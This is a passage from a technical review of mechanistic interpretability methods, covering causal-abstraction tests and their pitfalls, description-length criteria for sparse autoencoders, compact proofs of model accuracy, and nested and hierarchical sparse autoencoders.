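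Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test itself. They apply it to the third neuron of the toy network, direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shortened vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By that standard, this faithful direction is an illusion too. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a faithful direction may well include some of that variation.

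The output is 1.8 only when the vector is left shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length one to strengthen their case, but the output then returns to 5 and the third neuron passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because removing the ignored part from either direction leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues' broader complaint still holds, since neither version of the test separates the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. They think real models differ, because such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

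Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2 per cent of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They call that a failure to find any structure, and report accuracies of around 85 per cent in their own work on a larger model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that accounts for half of the preference matters even if it flips almost no predictions by itself.

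The reply seems right about accuracy. Anyone who demands a high score would have rejected the MLP direction, so the experiment shows the danger of accepting partial effects, but not that a false variable can score well in a real language model.

### When the map is too flexible

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to expose a variable. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some variables may be encoded non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, provided that:

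- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each variable and leave at least one spare in every layer;
- the network solves the task.

The second condition is important because, if each activation belongs to one input, the map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and place the value in its own coordinate. After a swap, the map must turn the mixed coordinates back into an activation. This can be any activation, including one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. This cannot happen in the addition network above, because 2 + 3 + 4 and 1 + 4 + 4 give it the same activation. It probably can happen in language models, since Sutter and colleagues prove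 that untrained transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network and repeated the experiment on pairs of objects. Accuracy no longer dropped in later layers and was nearly perfect throughout. It still exceeded 80 per cent on an untrained network. However, accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small to learn it.

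They then ran the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the flexible map reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step they tested. The map had evidently learned to do the task itself. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

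Restricting the map to rotations brings back much of the contrast. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. But this restriction assumes that networks encode variables in a particular way, and it will miss any variable encoded differently. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma in their title. They advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to think the variable is encoded linearly.

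Another restriction is to test the map on new material. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. This control is more useful than the theorem might suggest, because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one without assuming linearity. However, the result comes from one task, and a map could still generalise for the wrong reasons.

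### Linear maps can invent variables too

In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an example that the earlier dispute lacked, a false variable that scores highly. They consider two directions in a layer. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, such as sentences about a man and sentences about a woman. A steering direction changes the output, for instance from "is" to "are". Even if the network never connects the two, a linear map can link them, so that swapping the subject's gender appears to control the verb's number. They call the result a parasite feature.

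They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever

g / r > (m + s) / 2d

Here d is the minimum distance of each group from zero along the discriminative direction, and r is the largest spread within a group. Along the steering direction, s is the threshold at which the output changes, m is the largest activation, and g is the smallest gap between any activation and the threshold. The groups must be compact and well separated relative to the push needed to change the output. The map then rotates the difference between the groups onto the steering direction and stretches it until it crosses the threshold. One could limit the stretching, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does by using linear maps that never lengthen a vector. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for pure rotations, under stricter assumptions.

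The experiments used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two coordinates. This made gender appear to control verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. That spurious result is harmless because nobody would propose such an algorithm. A second result is more worrying because the variable had already been proposed as plausible in an interpretability benchmark. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it may compute whether the last digits carry a one. If it does, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by the linear map could.

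Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved prompts to points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. In a control with genuine subject-verb agreement, each group of sentences lay, before being moved, in the region that produced its verb form.

Removing the two-dimensional space altogether reduced Llama's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random spaces of the same size left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the supposed carry variable. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use that variable, but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

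Checks like these are harder to standardise than an accuracy score. A parasite feature joins directions that are "causally independent" in the network, a phrase Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not formally define. They suggest that two directions should usually count as causally independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along one does not shift the point at which the other changes the output. An analyst can measure the second condition, but the first requires a judgement about which concepts are related.

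## Description length and the choice of resolution

Reconstruction tests don't determine how much error to accept, and intervention tests don't determine how detailed the proposed algorithm should be. More detailed descriptions are usually more accurate, so choosing a resolution requires weighing the added detail against the gain in accuracy. Minimum description length (MDL), a principle from statistics, measures both in bits so that they can be compared. It ranks descriptions by the total number of bits needed to send the data to another person, counting both the description and the corrections for its errors.

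### Counting the bits

Suppose we want to send a friend an activation, using a dictionary of D latents of which k are active. The friend needs to know which latents are active, how strong each one is, and how to correct the error they leave. The friend also needs a copy of the dictionary:

bits per activation = log₂ C(D, k) + k·b + error bits + dictionary bits / N

C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of D, b is the number of bits for each strength, and N is the number of activations that share the dictionary.

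Naming 10 active latents out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, and naming 8 out of 16,000 takes about 96. Recording each active latent's strength with 8 bits adds 80 bits in the first case and 64 in the second, for totals of about 158 and 160. The larger dictionary has the lower L0 but a slightly longer description. If we record the strengths more finely, at more than about 9.3 bits each, the larger dictionary gives the shorter description.

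These totals ignore the errors. If a dictionary's error behaves like Gaussian noise spread evenly over n dimensions, an ideal code can reduce it to a tolerated level at a cost of

error bits = (n/2) log₂(σ² / T)

Here σ² is the squared error the dictionary leaves and T is the squared error we will accept. If σ² is at or below T, this term is zero. The table applies this to a layer with 768 dimensions and adds a cruder description with only three active latents. The errors are invented and are given as shares of the activation's variance.

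| Active latents | Error left | Bits at T = 30% | Bits at T = 10% | Bits at T = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 1,000 | 30% | 51 | 660 | 1,044 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 10% | 158 | 158 | 542 |
| 8 of 16,000 | 8% | 160 | 160 | 421 |

The shortest description that meets a tolerance T is different for each T. We can define a description as "faithful at a chosen resolution" if it is the shortest one that meets the T we chose.

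The dictionary itself also takes bits to describe. At 8 bits per number, the small one takes about 6 million bits and the large one about 98 million. At the 5 per cent tolerance, the large dictionary saves 121 bits per activation, so it makes up for its extra size after about 760,000 activations. SAE training sets often contain billions of activations, but on a small data set the small dictionary would give a shorter total description even at that tolerance.

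### Choosing an SAE by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey introduced this approach for SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), calling it MDL-SAEs. They set a tolerance for either the reconstruction error or the network's loss when it runs on the reconstruction. They then train several SAEs that meet it, round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. They don't count the bits needed to correct the remaining error, since every candidate is within the tolerance, or the bits needed to describe the dictionary, since that number stays fixed as the data grow. They give an approximate upper bound on the rest of the description length of L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, where B is the number of bits per strength.

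For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, they estimate that a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would take 13,993 bits. They conclude that a reasonable SAE describes the activations in fewer bits than either extreme.

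The last figure looks like an arithmetic slip. Naming one text out of all those possible takes 1,999 bits, and their formula then *adds* 7 bits for the strength, for a total of 2,006. Multiplying by 7 instead gives 13,993. The SAE still wins, but by much less. The comparison with raw activations is uneven too, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance. By the Gaussian formula above, an ideal code could send even structureless noise at that accuracy in about 1,470 bits. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from tolerating error. (The SAE's figure is also too high, since the bound charges for the order in which one lists the latents. Without that charge it falls to about 1,100.)

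Leaving out the dictionary's size has a worse consequence, because it again makes a lookup table count as a short description. If each of 8 billion activations has its own latent, identifying the right one takes only 33 bits. But the dictionary must store 768 numbers for every activation, so it grows as fast as the data, which makes this a very poor description. The imagined dictionary for GPT-2 avoids the problem by covering all possible texts, but an analyst working with a finite data set has to count the dictionary's size.

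The one real experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same test error and compared their description lengths. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide, sparse ones learned near-copies of whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but it rests on looking at samples of latents from simple images, and there is no such obvious right answer for a language model.

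Description length also limits one known fault of sparsity, which is that it rewards a dictionary for giving common pairs of features their own latents. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. A dictionary can have a latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0. If we encode each latent separately, the average number of bits for saying whether it is on is its entropy,

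H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is how often it is on. When A and B occur independently, two latents cost 0.938 bits per input and three cost 0.954, so the pair latent isn't worth having. When they occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, three latents cost only 0.685 bits and the pair latent pays for itself. Similar reasoning favours sending "bird" only after "animal", which saves bits but raises L0, and is one argument for nested dictionaries.

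A short description can still be useless to a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that understanding something involves compressing it, but point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. Ayonrinde and colleagues had therefore added a condition they call independent additivity, which requires that a reader can understand each latent separately and that the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. An SAE's decoder adds up directions, so it has this property as far as the activations go, but counting bits doesn't show whether the meanings add up in the same way.

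### Proof length as a measure of understanding

A description of activations leaves out what the network does with them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead looked at how much an explanation shortens a proof about the network's accuracy. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks answered correctly 99.92 per cent of the time.

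The most direct proof is to run a network on all 16.8 million inputs and count the right answers, which requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof must cover whole groups of inputs at once. Gross and colleagues did this using what they had worked out about how the networks operate. The attention mechanism, which sets how much the network draws on each number in the list, gives far more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network mostly copies the number with the most weight. The proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as it could, so a proof based on a poor explanation can guarantee only a low accuracy.

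They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations needed to check it. Four of their 102 strategies show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

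Splitting the network into its paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The last two proofs are about equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other because it uses the finding that some quantities in the network barely change with one of their inputs.

A more faithful explanation also seems to raise the guaranteed accuracy when the length stays fixed. Several of the short proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. The guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher in networks where this pattern was more dominant, and in the clearest case the pattern's dominance accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

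At the ends of the trade-off, an empty proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero, and the exhaustive proof gives the exact accuracy without explaining anything. An explanation should therefore be judged by whether it gives a better guarantee than other proofs of the same length.

The main obstacle is that small errors can combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the errors were small, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or just that nobody has found a short argument for why its errors stay small. Larger networks have many more steps at which errors can combine. Gross and colleagues also say that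 their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, even for this toy task.

### What the short description should describe

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three senses in which an explanation can be short: it can posit few things, take few bits to state, or be generated by a short program. These measures can rank explanations differently. In the worked example, the larger dictionary uses fewer active latents (8 against 10) but more bits. No general procedure can compute the shortest program, so in practice researchers have to use a particular code.

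Researchers disagree more deeply about what to encode. An SAE gives a short description of activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) want a short description of mechanisms, the parts of the computation that a network uses on some inputs and not on others. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue across several layers. A list of mechanisms needs only one entry for this fact, and only on inputs where the network uses it, whereas a list of active latents might need entries at each of those layers. To find mechanisms, their method splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with training losses that favour using few, simple components on each input.

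Bushnaq and colleagues, who extended this approach to a small language model, think that even the weights are only a stand-in for the computation people want to understand, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs. A short list of weights doesn't guarantee a short account of those steps. Two components might each take few bits to write down but jointly affect hundreds of neurons, each responding to a different combination of the two. Bushnaq and colleagues call their own measure "merely a proxy" and say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Their diagrams of how components influence one another don't fully describe the computation either, because nobody could compute the network's output from a diagram alone.

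A decomposition of the weights can also be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for every data point, chosen to give the right output there and used nowhere else. One final component, which is never used, makes the sum equal the original weights. Every input then needs only one component, but the decomposition reveals nothing about the network. To exclude such decompositions, they require that switching on any combination of the supposedly unused components barely changes the output. They don't know how strict this test should be. A weak test lets spurious components through, while a very strict one can reject good short descriptions because of random interference from circuits that hardly matter. They suggest testing the combinations that someone would realistically use to study or edit the network.

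In their philosophical paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat the network's computation as the thing to explain. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, on a given distribution of data. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness would rule out an end-to-end SAE that reaches the right prediction through the wrong later activations. But it doesn't limit length, so a complete copy of the network satisfies it perfectly. Also minimising description length favours smaller explanations, provided that one counts the bits for the steps as well as for the values they produce.

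For now, activations are the easiest of these targets to measure and the least informative about how a network computes. Compact proofs are more informative, but they measure the length of an argument about the network's accuracy, and Gross and colleagues needed a very simple network to make them work.

### Setting the resolution

After choosing what to explain, an analyst must choose how much error to accept. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's koan* that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". At the finest scale, the analyst would have to explain every bit of accumulated noise. At a very coarse scale, a table of which words tend to follow which short phrases recovers most of a language model's loss, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the analyst must also specify how to measure precision. They think the right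 level depends on the purpose, since crude steering needs less detail than a safety guarantee.

Vaintrob suggests lowering the precision of the network itself by adding noise that wipes out circuits whose benefit is small relative to their description length, and then studying what survives. More noise leaves a coarser network, with fewer side effects to confuse an experiment. Vaintrob concedes that most behaviours would probably fade gradually, so this would not produce clearly separate levels.

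Bushnaq and colleagues propose a single decomposition with several resolutions. Their current method estimates a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, but most values end up near 0 or 1. A future version could predict the tolerance at which each subcomponent drops out of the description. An analyst might then explain one prediction roughly with three subcomponents, more accurately with thirty, and completely with several hundred, without training a new decomposition each time. Fractional importances already allow some of this, although the training doesn't aim for it. The analyst would still have to choose a resolution, but could see how much accuracy each extra bit of description adds.

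The choice of code can also change the result. The simple bound for SAEs includes bits for the order of the active latents. In the worked example, it gives about 180 bits for 10 latents out of 1,000 and 176 for 8 out of 16,000, so the larger dictionary now has the shorter description. Researchers who use description length to set the width of a block of latents depend on the same kind of convention.

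The shortest description depends on the data because an efficient code gives shorter names to more common things. A latent for legal Latin that is active on one token in a thousand takes about 10 bits to name, but only 3 in a collection of court judgments where it is active on one token in eight. A dictionary that gives the shortest description of court judgments may therefore describe ordinary web text inefficiently. Bushnaq and colleagues see a practical use for this dependence, because decomposing a network only for the texts one cares about might take much less compute, though it would miss many of the network's parts.

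Two analysts who use the same code, tolerance, error measure and data will calculate the same description length for the same decomposition. They may still choose different decompositions, because each can compare only the ones they have trained, and two very different dictionaries can have description lengths as close as 158 and 160 bits.

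## Families of features at several levels of detail

The simplest way to set an SAE's resolution is to choose its dictionary size. A larger dictionary can replace a broad latent, such as one for dogs, with narrower ones for corgis, greyhounds and other breeds, which researchers call feature splitting. In an early example, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text in a larger dictionary.

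Feature splitting would do little harm if it ended in a final list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a list canonical and require it to be unique, complete and atomic (no unit on it divides into smaller ones). Their experiments suggest that no single size of SAE produces a list that is both complete and atomic.

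### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. As the dictionaries grew, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The larger dictionaries might have lower error because they contain new features, or because they describe the old ones more compactly.

To separate these explanations, Leask and colleagues copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the copied latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined SAE adds it twice, so they call the copied latent a reconstruction latent. Copying a corgi latent into an SAE with a dog latent could make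 the reconstruction worse, because both latents would add the "dog" part of the activation.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this kind of comparison, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs that activate this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. The smaller dictionary is therefore missing some features, as well as being coarse.

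Reconstruction latents can still be useful if they replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues swapped groups of similar latents between the two SAEs, which lowered L0 on average and usually reduced the error. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the rest. But some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as if combining them. The sparsity rule explains this because it rewards combined latents, while splitting alone does not explain it.

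If large dictionaries contain such combinations, we should be able to take them apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from parts that respond to scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

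The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the SAE's directions, whereas the best four directions from a random dictionary of the same size would explain only about 5 per cent of a random direction. But the unexplained 45 per cent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The result also concerns the geometry of the SAE's directions, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

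The parts were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. Small dictionaries therefore miss features, and large ones contain combinations of features that smaller ones represent separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical list, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they don't rule out that another method could find canonical units.

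Another goal is a family of related features, from broad to narrow, in which each level is usable by itself. This goal doesn't assume that features have one correct size, so "dog" and "corgi" can both be good units, and neither has to be atomic. The levels also have to fit together. The dog latent should be active on texts about corgis, the corgi latent should add something more specific, and the broad latents should describe the activation as well as they can without the narrow ones.

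### Nested dictionaries

An ordinary SAE has a reason to break such a family apart. Suppose the activation for a dog in general is a vector u, and a corgi adds a perpendicular vector v, both of length one. An SAE can reconstruct u and u + v perfectly in two ways:

- The dog latent has direction u and is active on all dogs, while the corgi latent has direction v.
- The dog latent has direction u but is silent on corgis, while the corgi latent has direction (u + v)/√2.

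On text about a corgi, the first dictionary uses two latents whose values sum to 2, while the second uses one latent with a value of √2, about 1.41. The second has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty, but its "dog" latent represents only dogs other than corgis. This is feature absorption, in which a broad latent stops responding to cases that a narrower one covers.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to prevent this by putting the latents in a fixed order and training several dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary contains the first m₁ latents, the next contains the first m₂, and so on, like a set of Russian dolls. Each one has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

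x̂ₘ = b + Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the dictionary sizes m

A further term keeps latents from falling out of use, and a separate rule controls how many are active.

In our example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the dog latent and the full one contains both latents. On a corgi text, the smallest dictionary's error is ‖v‖² = 1 if the dog latent is active and ‖u + v‖² = 2 if it is silent. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so the nested loss favours a dog latent that responds to corgis. Sparsity still favours a dog latent that stays silent, so nesting can reduce absorption but can't rule it out.

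Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, in which a child feature could occur only with its parent. The ordinary SAE's parent latents did not activate when a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost exactly, helped by training that targeted the true average number of active features. The data also had as many dimensions as features, so the features didn't need superposition. In the harder synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, a Matryoshka SAE recovered few of the true features.

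In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary had a latent that responded to female words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In a larger ordinary dictionary, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer responded to the name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still responded to the name.

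The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues looked for latents that indicate a word's first letter and checked how often those latents failed while one for a specific word took over. They compared the Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE of the ordinary kind, both with 40 active latents on average:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
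|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Absorption dropped sharply, while explained variance fell by only two percentage points. The network's loss with the reconstruction in place was comparable when more latents were active, and automated explanation scores were about the same. Training took roughly 50 per cent longer with five nested dictionaries. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE improved or held steady on almost every measure, whereas other designs often got worse. The drop in absorption addresses one of the problems that Leask and colleagues described, but the absorption score covers only first-letter features, which are unusually tidy for broad features.

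### Adding parents and children

The order of latents in a Matryoshka SAE gives some idea of how broad each one is, but it doesn't show which latents belong together. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build these relations into the SAE. They start from a geometry that Park and colleagues had found in language models. On this account, a category such as "dog" has a direction that indicates whether the concept is present, and also a small subspace for the kinds of dog. In that subspace, the breeds form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a pyramid. The vector for a breed is a sum:

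corgi = dog + (corgi, given dog)

The second term contains only what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, like v in our example.

Their hierarchical SAE copies this arrangement. It has a fairly small top-level dictionary, and each latent in it has its own small SAE for more specific children:

x̂ = Σⱼ [zⱼ dⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Pⱼ x)], summed over the active parents j

The dog latent has value zⱼ and direction dⱼ. The matrix Pⱼ maps the activation into the small subspace for breeds, SAEⱼ selects one breed, and Uⱼ maps the result back. A corgi latent can be active only when the dog latent is, and the SAE does no computation for breeds when there is no dog. The loss includes the error of the whole reconstruction and, with a weight of 0.1, the error of the reconstruction from the parents alone, so the parents have to represent something themselves.

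Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activations that Gemma 2 2B produced on Wikipedia articles. They report lower reconstruction error than an ordinary TopK SAE, a smaller increase in the model's loss, and equal or better interpretability. One parent feature responds to marriage and has child features for weddings, engagements and divorce. This family is looser than one with dogs as the parent and corgis as a child, because divorce isn't a kind of marriage.

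Matching pursuit, which Costa and colleagues adapted for SAEs in 2025, changes how the SAE selects latents. An ordinary SAE computes all of its latents at once. Matching pursuit picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. If the activation is 2u + v, it first picks "dog", which has a dot product of 2, subtracts 2u, and then finds "corgi" in the remainder v. This is meant to extract broad features first and specific ones later.

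But this procedure doesn't guarantee that order. If the dictionary also has a corgi latent with direction (2u + v)/√5, its dot product is √5, about 2.24. Matching pursuit picks it first, and then nothing is left for the dog latent to explain. This is absorption again, and it fits the results in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's comparison on GPT-2 small, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did much worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting.

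### When a parent and child have nothing in common

Except in the hierarchical SAE, researchers still have to work out which latents are parents of which. The usual method relies on what Cao and colleagues call activation coverage:

coverage = (inputs on which both parent and child are active) / (inputs on which the child is active)

If a corgi latent is active on 1,000 tokens and a dog latent is active on 950 of them, the coverage is 0.95. The pair counts as parent and child if the coverage is above a chosen threshold.

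A latent that is active on every token would trivially pass this test with every possible child. Cao and colleagues found a latent that comes close to this. It was active on about 20 per cent of tokens, and they could find no interpretable meaning for it, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the more selective latents they examined.

Coverage can also assign unrelated children to less active parents. One latent in their own SAE responds mainly to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Coverage assigned it two sensible children with more specific meanings, but also one that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words and coverage counts any activation above zero. They found a similar unrelated pair, with a coverage of 0.98, in a Matryoshka SAE.

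Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, under which both directions have to help rebuild the child's concept:

score = min(t · d_child, t · d_parent)

The vector t is an estimate of the concept's true direction, obtained by training a linear classifier to distinguish the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. For a corgi latent, t should contain a "dog" part, so a dog latent scores well as its parent. The time latent scores poorly as a parent for political words. Coverage is still necessary because a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned slightly better with the concept "Monday" than the time latent did, even though the prefix latent responds to something unrelated.

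The Tree SAE is trained to satisfy both the coverage and reconstruction conditions. It assigns each child feature to one parent and sets the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive, which guarantees full coverage. To meet the reconstruction condition, it uses a nested loss like that of the Matryoshka SAE, so the parents must reconstruct the activation before the children refine it. Every few thousand steps, training also moves inactive children to parents that are very active or leave large errors.

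Cao and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one parent, one child and one concept. With an ordinary loss, the child can learn the whole concept while the parent points in an unrelated direction. The nested loss removes that solution but still allows the parent to learn the child's concept, so that a dog latent, for example, becomes a corgi latent.

On GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents, Tree SAEs did roughly as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations more accurately than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. They also produced many more parent-child pairs that passed both conditions. A pair passed only if the parent's and child's directions were both among the five in the dictionary that best matched t. Tree SAEs still produced more passing pairs when Cao and colleagues ignored the built-in tree and found pairs by coverage, although the test measures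 the condition that the loss was meant to encourage. Some pairs in the tree still violated the reconstruction condition, and Tree SAEs had more latents that were never active than other SAEs.

### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the network

A property that an SAE's architecture guarantees can't be evidence about the network. In the hierarchical SAE and the Tree SAE, a corgi latent never fires without its parent, even if the network stores corgis and dogs in unrelated ways. Better evidence would be a property that training could have failed to produce, or a hierarchy that appears in an SAE without a built-in tree.

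In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) provide some of this evidence for images. They trained six kinds of SAE, most with 6,144 latents and all with an L0 of 64, on activations from the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2 and from the language model Gemma 4 E2B as it processed images. After training, they built a graph for every SAE except the hierarchical one, linking a child latent to a parent if the parent was almost always active when the child was (a threshold of 0.9, weighted by how active the child was). They removed isolated fragments and latents with too many children, then tested the graph on separate images.

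They derived a list of requirements for a good hierarchy. With a dog parent and a corgi child, these come to:

- The images that activate the corgi latent should be more alike than those that activate the dog latent.
- The children of the dog latent should resemble one another.
- When the corgi latent is active, the dog latent should be active and usually at least as strong.
- When the dog latent is active, some breed latent should often be active too.
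- The dog latent should become stronger as its most active child does.

As a check, they applied the scores for the first two requirements to ImageNet, a set of labelled images with a known hierarchy of categories. By their measure, the child category was more specific than its parent in 94 per cent of pairs.

These are the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Besides the design of Bussmann and colleagues, they include a Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary sizes. (The table leaves out the sixth design, which resembled the ordinary SAE or did slightly worse.)

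| SAE | Variance unexplained | Latents in graph | Parents with children | Latents at third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 11.04% | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 10.71% | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.20% | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical | 11.45% | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.09% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary SAE is the best evidence that some of this structure comes from the encoder, because it was not trained to form a hierarchy. About a third of its latents still entered the graph, and the children were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to one another. However, children were seldom active at the same time as their parents, and the strengths of parent and child were often inconsistent.

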